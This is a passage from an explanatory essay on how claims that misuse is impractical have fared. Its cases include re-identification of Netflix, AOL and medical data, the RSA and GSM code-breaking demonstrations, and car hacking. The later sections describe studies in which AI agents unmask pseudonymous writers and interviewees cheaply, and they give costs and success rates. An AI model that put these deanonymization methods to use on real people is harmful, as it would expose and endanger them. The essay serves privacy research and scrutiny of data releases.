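To test real people, the researchers used the Internet Movie Database (IMDb), where users rate films publicly, often under their own names. Its terms of service restricted automated copying, so they looked at only a few dozen users. They found strong matches for two. They judged each match by the gap between the best candidate's score and the runner-up's, which was about 28 standard deviations for one of these users and 15 for the other. For nearly all the other users, it was no more than two. The researchers could not confirm either match with Netflix, but matches this strong are very unlikely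 to be accidents.

The editor of the data-mining newsletter KDnuggets objected, in a note in *Anonymity of Netflix Prize Dataset Broken* (2007), that two matches were far from exposing every user and that the method might work only on an "extreme few". Schneier also wrote, in *Anonymity and the Netflix Dataset*, that the researchers had not de-anonymized the whole dataset.

The objection is right about the number of people identified, and the paper calls the IMDb test a proof of concept. But two out of a few dozen is not a low success rate, because Netflix had published data on only about one subscriber in eight. Even if all those IMDb users had been subscribers, most would not have been in the data. The test doesn't show how many people rate films on both sites.

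Some readers of Schneier's blog blamed only the two users themselves for posting their opinions in public. Others replied that the two had posted only some of their opinions. Narayanan and Shmatikov drew conclusions about one user's politics and made guesses about his religious views from his private ratings, which they could not have done from what he had chosen to publish. The damage could also last, because if someone links your viewing history to your name, anything you later write about those films under a new pseudonym may lead back to you.

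### The cancelled second contest

In August 2009, a year and a half after the paper, Netflix announced a second contest. This time the data would include customers' demographic details as well as what they watched, which would have given anyone trying to identify them more information to use.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, contacted Netflix about it in October. Proskauer's *Netflix sued for largest voluntary privacy breach to date* (2009) reports that on 17 December subscribers filed a class action in a federal court in California over the first release, calling it "the largest voluntary privacy breach to date". One of the four named plaintiffs was "Jane Doe", a lesbian mother from Ohio. According to Courthouse News, the plaintiffs accused Netflix of violating the Video Privacy Protection Act and complained that their ratings were now a permanent public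 record.

Netflix settled the lawsuit and cancelled the contest in March 2010. In its statement, which appears in KDnuggets' *Next Neflix Prize cancelled due to privacy concerns* (2010), Netflix did not admit that the original assurance was wrong. The FTC did not rule on the assurance either. Mithal (2010), an official in the FTC's privacy division, wrote in a letter closing the inquiry that the decision to close it should not be read as a finding that no violation had occurred. Netflix had promised to release any future data only to researchers who signed a contract limiting how they could use it.

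The contest ended because of a demonstration and the legal risk that followed. The plaintiffs alleged that the release itself had harmed them, which does not show that a stranger had traced them. No actual misuse of the data is known, although someone who used it to look up a colleague would have had little reason to say so.

### AOL's search records

Two months before the Netflix Prize began, the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches that roughly 658,000 users had made from March to May 2006. AOL had replaced their screen names with numbers. After an outcry, it took the data down, and its spokesman Andrew Weinstein called the release "a screw up". In his full statement, quoted in *AOL* (Arrington, 2006), Weinstein said that there was "no personally-identifiable data linked to these accounts", but conceded a few lines later that searches themselves sometimes contain such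 information.

Two days after that concession, *A Face Is Exposed for AOL Searcher No. 4417749* (Barbaro and Zeller, 2006) traced one user to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, Georgia. She had searched for landscapers in Lilburn, homes sold in a particular subdivision, and several people called Arnold. When a reporter read her some of the searches, she confirmed that they were hers and said, "My goodness, it's my whole personal life."

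Identifying Arnold was easier in one respect than identifying people in the Netflix data, because the clues were in plain English. The reporters needed no statistics and only had to read patiently through hundreds of searches, which a language model can now do. The identification was also better confirmed, because Arnold could say whether they had the right person.

Her searches were a poor guide to her life, however. She had looked up hand tremors, dry mouth and bipolar disorder, and a stranger might have concluded that she was seriously ill. She told the reporters that she often researched medical conditions for her friends. Narayanan and Shmatikov's guesses about their IMDb user could be wrong in the same way. Someone can find the right record and still draw the wrong conclusions from it, which may be worse for the person than an accurate leak.

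Weinstein said he did not know of anyone identifying other users, though several bloggers claimed to have done so. The San Mateo Daily Journal reports that AOL's chief technology officer left and the company fired two other workers. Copies of the data continued to circulate.

### The governor's hospital record

The best-known re-identification is older than either of these. In the mid-1990s, the commission that handled health insurance for Massachusetts state employees gave researchers hospital records without names. According to the usual account, by the law professor Paul Ohm, Governor William Weld assured the public that deleting the identifiers had protected patients' privacy. Latanya Sweeney, a graduate student at MIT, then bought the voter list for Cambridge, where Weld lived, for $20. Six people on it shared his birth date, three of them were men, and only one of those men lived in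 his postal district. Sweeney used his birth date, sex and postal district to find his hospital record, which she sent to his office.

Barth-Jones (2012), in *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information*, argues that this story makes re-identification look much easier than it is. The voter list had 54,805 names, but about 99,000 people lived in Cambridge. An unregistered man with the same birthday could have been the real patient. Barth-Jones, an epidemiologist at Columbia University, found 174 men aged 50 in Weld's district in the 2000 census. If their birthdays are spread evenly over the year, the chance that none of the other 173 shared Weld's is

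(364/365)¹⁷³ ≈ 62%

which is well short of proof. The voter list had already ruled out the registered men, though. If about 35% of the 174 were unregistered, which is Barth-Jones's estimate for adults in Cambridge generally, the same arithmetic gives about 85%. That is a good bet, but still not a certainty.

According to Barth-Jones, news coverage made the match certain. Weld had collapsed on stage at a graduation ceremony in May 1996, and local television showed it repeatedly. Newspapers reported which hospital he went to, the tests he had and the diagnosis. Anyone could have found his record from these reports without a voter list.

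This account convincingly explains why Weld was an easy target, but it does little to support the assurance. Television reports are auxiliary information, just as a voter list is, and the people who released the records hadn't allowed for either. Barth-Jones makes a stronger point about other Cambridge residents. He estimates that at most 29% could have been vulnerable to a voter-list attack, and only if they were also in the hospital data, which few of them were.

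Ordinary patients could also be identified. *Only You, Your Doctor, and Many Others May Know*, a later study by Sweeney, used newspaper reports about people in hospital to search records that Washington State made available, and found the matching record 43% of the time. The state then tightened its rules. These patients had all been in the news, so the figure doesn't apply to someone whose illness nobody reported.

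### Thirty years of Australian medical bills

In August 2016 Australia's Department of Health put the medical bills of a tenth of the population online, covering 1984 to 2014. It had done more to protect privacy than Netflix or AOL. According to OAIC's *MBS/PBS data publication* (2018), a report by the national privacy regulator, the department encrypted the identity numbers of patients and doctors, gave only a year of birth, merged the states into four regions, removed very rare services, and shifted each patient's dates by up to 14 days. The regulator accepted that the department had acted in good faith, believing it had protected everyone's privacy.

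Within six weeks, three researchers at the University of Melbourne had broken the encryption on the doctors' numbers. The department took the data down the same day, but people had already downloaded it about 1,500 times. The health minister, Sussan Ley, admitted that doctors could be identified but reportedly said, "No patient information has been compromised", according to *Stop the Open Data Bus, We Want to Get Off* (2019).

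The Melbourne team then tried to find patients without breaking any encryption. They collected facts about well-known Australians from Wikipedia and news stories, such as their children's birth dates or the date of an operation, and looked for records that fitted (Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague, 2017, *Health Data in an Open World*). They ran 43 searches and got seven unique matches.

They did not claim to have identified seven people, because the data covered only a tenth of the population and a unique match could be a coincidence, with the real person in the other nine tenths. They checked the matches against national figures on how often doctors billed for each service. One match, based on an operation, had up to a nine in ten chance of being wrong. In another case, a politician seemed to match a record of a test for a rare disease, but the national figures showed four such tests in the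 right place and period, and the match turned out to be false. They thought three or four of the seven matches were probably right, which is roughly what you would expect, since a one-tenth sample should include about four of 43 people.

The details that make records useful for research often also make them recognisable. Using only the mother's year of birth and the approximate dates of her children's births, the researchers found more than 55,000 women with a unique record. Shifting the dates by up to 28 days would still have left about 30,000 women with unique records. Shifting them by up to 90 days would have left more than 9,000, while making the data useless for many studies of pregnancy. Netflix had the same problem with its ratings.

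The regulator nevertheless concluded that patients were not "reasonably identifiable", which is the test in Australian privacy law. It accepted that a person is identifiable if someone could work out who they are from the available information, but said there wasn't enough evidence that the steps were reasonable to take. The Melbourne team thought anyone with the skills of a computing undergraduate could take them. The regulator did find that the department had broken the law, both over the doctors' details and in how it prepared the release as a whole. It also doubted whether anyone could make data this detailed safe for full public release while keeping it useful.

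By March 2018 no patient or doctor had complained to the department that the release had interfered with their privacy, according to OAIC's *Department of Health enforceable undertaking*. That is only mildly reassuring, because patients had no way of knowing whether someone had looked them up. Culnane and colleagues point out that a health insurer could use the amounts paid to match the bills to its own customers, and that this might never be reported. The government also tried and failed to make re-identifying its published data a crime. Such a law would have been more likely to stop researchers from reporting a weakness than to stop an insurer from using one.

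### Whether de-identification works when done properly

Defenders of de-identification say that the famous failures involved badly prepared data. Khaled El Emam, a specialist in health-data privacy, and colleagues reviewed the published attacks in 2011 and found few successful ones on data prepared to accepted standards. Ann Cavoukian, who was Ontario's privacy commissioner, and Daniel Castro, of a technology think tank, also argued that de-identification works. The Future of Privacy Forum's *New Study Shows Need for De-identification Best Practices* made the same argument after Sweeney had re-identified participants in a public genome project from their birth date, sex and postal code. The group called Sweeney's research important but denied that it discredited the whole approach.

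Those who defend these claims have a good case when the attack relies on matching records to a voter list. The US health privacy rules known as HIPAA, in force since 2003, were partly a response to the Weld affair, and Barth-Jones says they would have prevented anyone from finding Weld this way. According to *Risks to Patient Privacy*, a study of hospital data in Maine and Vermont, most states follow a version of one HIPAA method when they release patient records. Sweeney once estimated that birth date, sex and five-digit postal code were enough to single out 87% of Americans. A publisher who removes or blurs those three facts takes away most of that risk.

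Narayanan replied in July 2014 with Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist. Nextgov's *Here's Why You May Never Be Truly Anonymous in a Big Data* (2014) summarises their argument that de-identification works neither in theory nor in practice, and that its defenders create a "false sense of security" by underestimating attackers. They cited a study of smartphone location records in which four points were enough to single out 95% of people, and said that even committed supporters of de-identification admit there is no robust way to anonymise such data. They also argued that experts don't know how vulnerable a given dataset is.

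The two sides are mostly talking about different data. The usual standards assume that the publisher can list the facts an outsider might know, such as age and postal code, and make them less precise until every person looks the same as several others. That is reasonable for a table with ten columns, but it fails for films, locations or decades of medical bills, where there are thousands of columns and a colleague might happen to know any of them. The Australian medical bills were as revealing as the Netflix ratings, so the difference is not between health data and other data.

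They also disagree about what a lack of successful attacks proves. El Emam's finding could mean that well-prepared data are safe, or that few researchers had tried to attack them and any other attackers had not published their results. A count of published attacks can't distinguish between these explanations. In their 2019 article, Narayanan and Shmatikov say the publisher should have to show that nobody can link the data to individuals, rather than leaving critics to show that somebody can. They would still use de-identification inside a company, to "keep honest people honest".

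Taken literally, this requires publishers to prove a negative, and no one can foresee every fact that might become public. Narayanan and Shmatikov prefer differential privacy, a method that adds random noise to results so that including any one person changes them only slightly. Its mathematical guarantee holds whatever the attacker knows, but the strength of that guarantee depends on a number called epsilon (ε), and the risk grows in proportion to *e*^ε. Researchers usually consider a value of about 1 acceptable. One analysis found that Apple was using 16 per day, which makes the risk *e*¹⁵, or about 3.3 million, times higher than at a value of 1. A company can therefore truthfully advertise a mathematically proven method and still offer very little protection.

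In the Netflix and Australian cases, officials favored controlling who gets the data. The FTC closed its inquiry after Netflix promised to use contracts, and the Australian regulator suggested giving detailed records only to trusted recipients. Narayanan and Shmatikov complained in 2019 that privacy laws, including Europe's, still rely substantially on de-identification.

### How the assurances held up

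| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| You "probably couldn't identify" even your own ratings reliably (Netflix, 2006) | Wrong when made |
| "No personally-identifiable data" was linked to the search accounts (AOL, 2006) | Wrong when made |
| Deleting identifiers had protected patients' privacy (Weld, as Ohm tells it) | Wrong when made |
| HIPAA's rules would have stopped a voter-list search for Weld (Barth-Jones, 2012) | Held within its stated limits |
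| "No patient information has been compromised" (Ley, 2016) | Unresolved |
| Patients in the Australian data were not "reasonably identifiable" (OAIC, 2018) | Unresolved |
| De-identification works (Cavoukian and Castro) | Unresolved |

The data were already vulnerable when Netflix published them, although the company had qualified its claim with "probably" and "reliably" and the research that refuted it appeared only later. Netflix also made the claim unusually easy to disprove by applying it even to someone who knew *all* their own ratings, when eight were enough to identify someone's record.

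AOL could truthfully say that it had attached no names to the accounts, but it made a broader claim, which it contradicted in its next paragraph.

Whether Ley's statement was correct depends on the meaning of "compromised". The statement may have been correct in September 2016 if it meant that no outsider had yet put a name to a patient's record, although nobody could have checked with everyone who had downloaded the data. Culnane and colleagues' results are strong evidence against the statement if it meant that nobody could identify a patient.

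## Claims that identifying anonymous writers takes too much work

People who complain about an employer on a forum under a false name usually know that a determined reader could identify them from details in their posts, such as a city, a degree, a job title or an unusual hobby. Most have been safe because identifying them would mean reading hundreds of posts, taking notes and searching for people who fit, and hardly anyone is worth that much trouble. In the terms used for the key-copying machine, this is a claim that misuse is impractical. It is less definite than Netflix's promise because it was mostly an assumption that users made for themselves.

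### Practical obscurity

Lawyers call this kind of protection practical obscurity. *A History of Practical Obscurity* (File, 2017) defines it as the idea that people have a privacy interest in information that "is not secret but is nonetheless difficult to obtain". Scholars often trace it to a 1989 US Supreme Court ruling about a rap sheet, a summary of one person's criminal record compiled from public documents. According to an explanation collected by InterPARES Trust, a research project on archives, anyone could in theory have found the same facts, but only with an unrealistic amount of time and effort. The Court held that the person still had a privacy interest in them.

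Internet users rely on obscurity perhaps more than on anything else to protect their privacy, according to research cited in *The Case for Online Obscurity* (Hartzog and Stutzman, 2021). They have little other protection if it fails. In *On the Right to Obscurity*, Hartzog and Selinger (2026) complain that American lawmakers and judges have largely failed to protect obscurity. Davis (2001) was already calling for a rethink of obscurity in *Electronic Access to Information and the Privacy Paradox*, when public records were moving online.

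The obstacle to identifying people who wrote under false names was the skilled labour it took. The method that identified people in the Netflix data needed a table of films, scores and dates, and forum comments don't come in tables. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, write that the older attacks took expertise, custom engineering and laborious rules of thumb, which "served as a practical bottleneck".

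### A test on 338 Hacker News users

In February 2026, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues tested whether large language models (LLMs) could identify anonymous writers, in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. To be able to check the results, they chose 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, whose public profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. They removed names, links and usernames, then gave the rest to an AI agent, a model that can search the web on its own.

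They measured the results by precision, the share of guesses that are right, and recall, the share of all targets correctly identified. A program can nearly always raise its precision by guessing only when it is confident, but this lowers its recall, so neither figure means much alone. The agent correctly named 226 of the 338 people, a recall of 67%. It named the wrong person for 25 others and declined to guess for the rest, a precision of 90%.

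Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, or about $1.50 to $6 per correct name when failures are included. The researchers think a human investigator could have needed hours per person, but they didn't hire one to test this.

In a larger test, the researchers started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for each owner's account among about 89,000 Hacker News users. With precision set at 99%, an adapted version of the Netflix technique found 0.1% of the accounts, or about one, while the language models found 45.1%, or about 445. The older technique was at a disadvantage because the researchers had to reduce each person to a list of 332 yes-or-no facts before using it. The comparison fairly measures how far automation has come, but it doesn't show how a model compares with a skilled person.

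### Whether ordinary accounts are as easy to trace

All these people had linked their accounts to their real names. People who do that have little reason to avoid mentioning an employer or a home town, and such details can remain in their posts after the names are removed. Lermen and colleagues accept that the profiles were "much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts". For ethical reasons, they didn't test the agent on truly anonymous Hacker News or Reddit users, so the share it would identify is unknown, though probably well below 67%.

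Another of their tests shows that people who write little are still fairly well hidden from this technique. The researchers took 9,781 Reddit users who discussed films and tried to match each one's posts in the main film forum with the same person's posts in smaller ones, using only their opinions of films. At 90% precision, they matched 8.5% of users. The figure was 3.1% among people who had mentioned just one film in both places and 48.1% among those who had mentioned ten or more.

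The tests were also easy in a less obvious way, because nearly always there was a right answer to find. A stalker who looks for somebody's secret account may be looking for one that doesn't exist. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for the effect:

precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of targets who have a matching account. Of those targets, T is the share the program matches to the right account, and M is the share it matches to the wrong one. F is the share of targets without a matching account for whom the program still names an account.

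In a hypothetical case where T is 45% and M and F are both 0.5%, precision is 99% if every target has an account. If only one target in 100 has one, the same program's precision falls to 47%, meaning that more than half of the matches it reports are wrong.

The researchers respond that a program can be set to accept only stronger matches. They report that theirs would still find about 9% of the people who could be found, at 90% precision, even if only one target in 10,000 had a match. This result deserves less confidence than the others because it requires a false-match rate (F) of no more than about one in a million, and they tested the program on only 5,000 people without a match. The program presumably made no false matches among those 5,000 at its strictest setting, but that could easily happen even if F were really one in 5,000, which would lower precision to about 4%.

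### Anthropic's interviews with scientists

On 4 December 2025 the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews that its model Claude had conducted with professionals, including 125 scientists, about their use of AI. In its announcement, Anthropic (2025) wrote that all the interviewees had given informed consent to the public release of their transcripts, but it did not promise that nobody could identify them.

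Anthropic came closest to a promise in its interview script for the general workforce, a separate group from the scientists. Li (2026) reports in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* that the script included the assurance "anything you share won't be personally attributed to you". Strictly, this covers only what Anthropic itself would do with people's names, but a participant could easily have taken it to mean more. Li also notes that the company hasn't disclosed the full consent process.

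Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, had her first results within a day of the release. She found 24 scientists who mentioned published work, and an ordinary model with web search linked six of them to a specific publication. Some of these publications were single-author theses, which identified the interviewee. The others narrowed the search to a team of co-authors. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. The transcripts included remarks that the scientists may not have wanted their colleagues to read, such as doubts about their own technical skills and criticism of those colleagues.

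The day after the release, Li wrote to Anthropic asking it to take the data down, at least temporarily, and to ask the participants for consent again. Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to the release of the raw transcripts, and that it had advised them not to share identifying details if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called its redactions "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It then clarified in the dataset's description what people had consented to, but had done nothing else by 8 January 2026. Northeastern University's *Anthropic’s ‘anonymous’ interviews cracked by professor with an LLM* (2026) reports that a spokesperson said in February that no response was attributed to any individual, and that Anthropic follows "rigorous de-identification protocols" in research where people expect anonymity.

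Anthropic therefore made no infeasibility claim that Li could refute, which is to its credit compared with Netflix. However, it disclaimed the protection only after Li reported the problem, and readers who see blacked-out details will naturally assume that someone is trying to hide the speaker's identity.

Lermen and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, repeated the experiment on 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. They judged that the agent identified nine correctly and two incorrectly, and it gave no name for the other 22. They warn that the exact accuracy of their experiment and of Li's "cannot be fully verified", because nobody outside Anthropic can check the matches against a list of participants.

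Li and her colleagues later tried to identify the interviewees in all 1,250 interviews, in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) and again in *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026).

| Study | Interviews tried | Matches | What counted as a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 24 | 6 | A specific publication, checked by hand |
| Lermen and colleagues | 33 | 9 | A person, judged by hand |
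| Li and colleagues | 1,250 | 53 | A person or a small group, such as a paper's authors, with evidence that could be checked |
| Wen and Li | 1,250 | 43 | The same person in at least three of four runs |

The success rate drops from about a quarter to 3.4% mainly because the earlier experiments selected scientists who had described their research. Most people's jobs don't produce searchable publications. The last row also has a weakness, since repeating a search filters out lucky guesses but not a mistake that the model makes every time.

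Wen and Li told Anthropic about their matches, but the company does not seem to have commented on them publicly. Reddit, Hacker News and LinkedIn don't appear to have responded to the February results either. Anthropic tells participants whose interviews are completed after 23 March 2026 that it may publish their "de-identified responses", consistent with the choices they make. "De-identified" is a stronger claim than "courtesy", and outsiders will be able to test it on any responses the company publishes.

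### Later results from 2026

Wen and Li got round the lack of known answers by having a model write 822 imaginary interviews based on real people who had once answered questions on Reddit under their own names. The best models identified the people behind 47% to 48% of the interviews. Two of those models were open-weight, which means anyone can download and run them, so a company that tries to block requests to identify writers can't block every such request. On average, the models confidently and correctly identified 51% of professors but only 6% of actors. The people in the study had a public presence, and Wen and Li warn against treating the figures as a risk for the whole population.

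Some models can now identify writers without a search. Iyyer (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 single pieces of writing and asked who wrote them, with no web access and no list of candidates. The model correctly named the reviewer for 55% of 15,000 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. The reviews had never been public, so it presumably recognised the reviewers from their other work. It also gave the right username for 69% of comments by Reddit users who had posted more than 500 times in the past year. A username isn't a real name, however. The method also depends on how much of a person's writing the model saw in training, so it is a much greater threat to academics and prolific posters than to somebody who writes a single anonymous complaint.

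### What happens when the price falls

The comparison with a human investigator that was missing in February came in December, though for a related task. *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿, covers a paper in which researchers from ETH Zurich, Cedar Research and METR had AI agents compile dossiers on about 140 consenting volunteers. In one test, AI costing $16 matched the results of a professional private investigator who cost nearly $300. Of the 89 volunteers who read their full dossiers, 27% thought the contents could seriously harm them or someone close to them.

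Lermen and colleagues make a point of saying that their agent used the same clues a skilled investigator would notice. The models made the work cheaper, and for a claim about cost that is enough. Tracing someone pays off for an attacker when

pV > c

where p is the chance of success, V is what the name is worth to the attacker and c is the cost of trying. If one attempt in ten succeeds, a $300 investigator makes sense only for a name worth more than $3,000, while a $4 agent makes sense at $40. Few forum users have an enemy who would pay $3,000, but a scammer, an angry former partner or an employer looking for a leaker might well spend $40. Going through 10,000 accounts would cost $3 million at the investigator's price and $40,000 at the agent's. This leaves out the cost of acting on a wrong name, which falls partly on a stranger.

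The assumption that tracing an ordinary account takes too much work was reasonable when only a human investigator could do it, but it **no longer holds**, at least for people who have written a lot about themselves. It may still hold for people who post rarely and vaguely. None of these experiments documents a real stalker or employer using a model to trace an account.

The claim that identifying anonymous writers takes too much work holds only until the work becomes easier. This matters especially for writing because old posts stay online. Someone who chose a false name in 2012 may have judged the risk correctly at the time, but the name has to protect them for as long as the post is online, and they can't go back and make what they wrote vaguer.

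Language models have also made it easier to disguise people before publication. Li and colleagues tried different ways of disguising the 53 interviews they had found to be traceable. After standard software removed names and similar details, three models could still identify between 26 and 40 of the speakers. After a language model rewrote the revealing passages, they could identify at most seven, and the text kept about three quarters of the information a researcher would want. Anthropic could use such a method on its next set of interviews, but the first set has been available to download since December 2025.

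## Claims that an attack needs too much computing power or special access

It is hard to estimate what an investigator would charge to trace a forum user. Cryptographers, who design the codes that keep messages secret, can often estimate the difficulty of an attack more exactly, because they can count the steps an attacker's computer would have to take and convert them into years. Other engineers say that an attack works only for someone with special access, such as the right radio or a cable plugged into the car. Both arguments that misuse is impractical depend on what the speaker assumes the attacker has.

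### The 40-quadrillion-year message

In August 1977 Scientific American printed a coded message from Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, the MIT researchers who invented RSA encryption. They offered $100 to the first person to read it. Anyone could encode a message with the 129-digit number they published, but the only known way to decode one was to find the number's two prime factors. Scientific American's *Record 232-digit number from cryptography challenge factored* reports that Rivest estimated this would take 40 quadrillion years "with the technology of the day". A team decoded the message in April 1994.

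The original estimate was a little different. *The Magic Words Are Squeamish Ossifrage*, the winning team's paper (Atkins, Graff and colleagues), traces it to a letter from Rivest to Martin Gardner, who wrote the magazine's column. For a 125-digit number, Rivest assumed that the attacker would use the best method then known, on a computer that took a billionth of a second to multiply two numbers of that size and find the remainder after dividing by a third. Nobody had such a computer in 1977, or even in 1994, so his assumption about equipment favoured the attacker. The title of Gardner's column, "A new kind of cipher that would take millions of years to break", left out the assumptions about both the method and the computer. Shamir told the team in 1994 that the inventors had felt sure the message would "never be recovered".

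At a billion multiplications a second, 40 quadrillion years allows about 1.3 × 10³³ multiplications. By 1994 Rivest couldn't remember how he had arrived at the estimate of 40 quadrillion years. Atkins and colleagues suspect that he used a method that needs at most 1.3 × 10³² multiplications and miscounted the zeros. If so, the estimate should have been 4 quadrillion years, which would have discouraged attackers just as much.

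By the 1990s mathematicians had better methods, computers were faster, and strangers could pool their machines over the internet. About 600 volunteers ran the team's program on more than 1,600 machines, mostly overnight and at weekends. One company ran it on a couple of fax machines. The volunteers' machines did about four-fifths of the main work, and a few large parallel computers did the rest. The table separates the effect of the method from that of the machines.

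| Method | Computers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Probably Rivest's, 1977 | Rivest's imaginary machine | 4 quadrillion years |
| Probably Rivest's, 1977 | The team's pooled machines | More than a quintillion years |
| The team's, 1994 | One 1980s workstation | About 1,100 years |
| The team's, 1994 | One 1990s workstation | About 120 years |
| The team's, 1994 | The team's pooled machines | About 220 days |
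| The team's, 1994 | Rivest's imaginary machine | Less than a day |

The second row is extrapolated from the speeds in the paper, and the first two rows are for the slightly easier 125-digit number. Only the 220 days was measured, and it excludes a final stage that took about two more days of computing.

Rivest's assumption about the method was by far the least accurate. The newer workstation was about nine times as fast as the older one, and pooling the machines made the work about 200 times faster again. The better method made it more than a quintillion times faster. The volunteers were still needed because the imagined machine did not exist, but they would have made almost no progress with the 1977 method.

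Rivest's estimate was roughly right under the conditions he set, so the verdict is **overtaken later**. The estimate of 40 quadrillion years left a large margin for faster computers but gave little protection against better methods of attack.

Forecasts were much more accurate when the method stayed the same. For the one the team used, the work grows roughly in line with

L(n) = exp(√(ln n · ln ln n))

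where n is the number under attack. The unit of work is the mips year, or one year on a computer that performs a million instructions per second. Researchers used an earlier result to predict that a 120-digit number would take about 950 mips years, and it took 825. The same reasoning gives about 4,200 for the 129-digit number, which actually took between 4,000 and 6,000.

The formula implies that a 155-digit number, a size in wide use at the time, would be about 92 times as hard to factor. Atkins and colleagues warned against any firm prediction about numbers of that size, because a newer method was already overtaking theirs. Other researchers factored a 155-digit number in 1999.

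### Eavesdropping on mobile phones

In 2009 most of the world's mobile phones used the GSM system, and most GSM networks encrypted the radio signal between phone and mast with the A5/1 cipher. That December the researcher Karsten Nohl announced that he and others had found a practical way to break the cipher. Decoding calls in real time would take about $30,000 of equipment. Claire Cranton, a spokeswoman for the GSM Association, the operators' trade body, replied, "This is theoretically possible but practically unlikely" (quoted in Techdirt, 2009).

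The association's longer statement names two obstacles to an earlier group's attack. The attack relied on a table of about two terabytes, which the GSMA compared to a pile of books 20 kilometres high, but shops already sold single hard disks of that size. An attacker would also have to pick out and record the right call, which needed a radio receiver and complex software. The GSMA thought the researchers had underestimated this part, and called their work "a long way from being a practical attack on GSM". eWEEK's *Mobile phone encryption crack downplayed by GSMA* quotes the spokeswoman using other parts of the same statement after Nohl's talk.

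The GSMA also noted that the knowledge needed for the software was "subject to intellectual property rights" and that interception is a crime in most countries. These obstacles would deter only people who obey the law, since someone willing to intercept illegally is unlikely to worry about intellectual property.

In August 2010, another hacker imitated a phone mast with cheap equipment. Fierce Network's *GSM cheaper to hack than ever* reports that the association still called the attack impractical because an eavesdropper would struggle to target a particular person and would have to be within range.

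At the Chaos Computer Club's congress in Berlin on 28 December 2010, Nohl and Sylvain Munaut eavesdropped on encrypted calls and text messages from start to finish, using four phones costing less than $15 each, a laptop and free software. Their summary of the talk, *Wideband GSM Sniffing* (Nohl and Munaut, 2010), complained that network operators had "not woken up to the threat yet". According to the report quoted in *Eavesdropping on GSM Calls* (Schneier, 2011), operators had relied on the difficulty of finding a specific phone and picking its signal out of the air, and the demonstration addressed both difficulties.

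Eavesdropping on GSM calls was harder than the price of the phones suggests. The toolkit took a year to build, according to The Next Web's *Hackers crack open GSM networks to eavesdrop on mobile calls* (2010), and few people had the skill to build another. PRIVACY Forum's *$15 phone, 3 minutes all that's needed to eavesdrop on GSM call* (2010), a post on a privacy mailing list, called the practical impact "considerably less alarming than it might appear".

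The GSMA's "long way" turned out to be about a year for hobbyists, so its claim was **overtaken later**. It may already have been **wrong when made** for the police. Borland writes in *Breaking GSM Security With a $15 Phone* that law enforcement agencies had long been able to do the same thing with equipment costing more than $50,000. Intelligence agencies had even more money, and Statewatch's *By cracking cellphone code, NSA has capacity for decoding private conversations* reproduces a 2013 news report that an internal document showed the US National Security Agency (NSA) could easily defeat the most widely used phone encryption. The document is evidence of the agency's capability, but not of how many people's calls it decoded.

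To its credit, the GSMA was already introducing a stronger cipher, A5/3, when it made these statements. It could have told customers that the old cipher was becoming less secure and that a replacement was coming.

### A cable inside the car

In July 2013 Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, security researchers with Pentagon funding, showed reporters that they could steer and brake a car with a laptop while somebody else was driving it. They used a 2010 Ford Escape and a 2010 Toyota Prius, and connected the laptop by cable to a socket inside the car.

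In the BBC's *Car hackers use laptop to control standard car*, Toyota and Ford both emphasised that the attack required physical access to the car. Toyota's spokesman said he didn't consider it "hacking", because somebody had to connect a device inside the car and a laptop there "would be apparent". He said Toyota concentrated on stopping wireless attacks from outside, had "very strict and effective firewall technology" against them, and believed its systems were "robust and secure". Ford called the attack a "highly aggressive direct physical manipulation of one vehicle" and denied that it endangered customers "on any mass level".

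Dark Reading's *Car Hackers Release Tools* quotes a version of the statement that Ford gave to a television programme, which leaves out the last four words and ends at "would not be a risk to customers". In that version Ford denies any risk to customers, while the version the BBC printed allows for a risk to an individual driver.

According to Autoblog's *Car hacker explains how he infiltrated two vehicles for research* (2014), the carmakers' trade group argued in a letter to Senator Edward Markey that anybody with access to a car can make it dangerous without a computer, for instance by cutting the brake lines. This is the same "adds nothing" defence as in the case of the key-copying machine, and it is fairly persuasive if the attacker has to get inside each car.

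However, university researchers in Washington and California had already taken control of a car remotely. Valasek told the BBC that he and Miller used a cable because others had "already proved you can remotely get into a car's network", and they wanted to find out what an intruder could do once inside. The companies nevertheless responded as though the demonstration had shown that entry required a cable.

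In July 2015, Miller and Valasek took over a 2014 Jeep Cherokee through the internet, without the cable their earlier work had needed. They turned its steering wheel, briefly disabled the brakes and shut down the engine. They also found thousands of other vehicles they could reach the same way. Fiat Chrysler, which made the Jeep, recalled 1.4 million vehicles. Scientific American's *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat* quotes Miller as saying that the "big difference" from their earlier work was that the new work "allowed remote attack".

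The 2013 replies that the recall is often said to have disproved did not come from Fiat Chrysler. Ford's statement was about "this particular attack", which did need a cable, so it **held within its stated limits**. Toyota's claim to be "robust and secure" against wireless attack is **unresolved**, because a weakness in a Jeep is little evidence of one in a Prius. The 2015 demonstration did far more to undermine the trade group's comparison with cutting brake lines, because a person can cut the lines of only one car at a time, whereas a remote attacker might reach thousands.

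None of this is evidence of real-world misuse. Alan Woodward, a security expert, told the BBC in 2013 that criminals wouldn't take long, but he also said that no criminal incident had yet occurred.

### A cipher that has held so far

AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, is the most widely used cipher of the kind in which the sender and receiver share a secret key. In its smallest version, AES-128, the key is a string of 128 ones and zeros. An attacker who can only guess therefore faces

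2¹²⁸ ≈ 3.4 × 10³⁸ keys

and a computer that tried a billion billion of them every second would need about 11 trillion years to get through them all.

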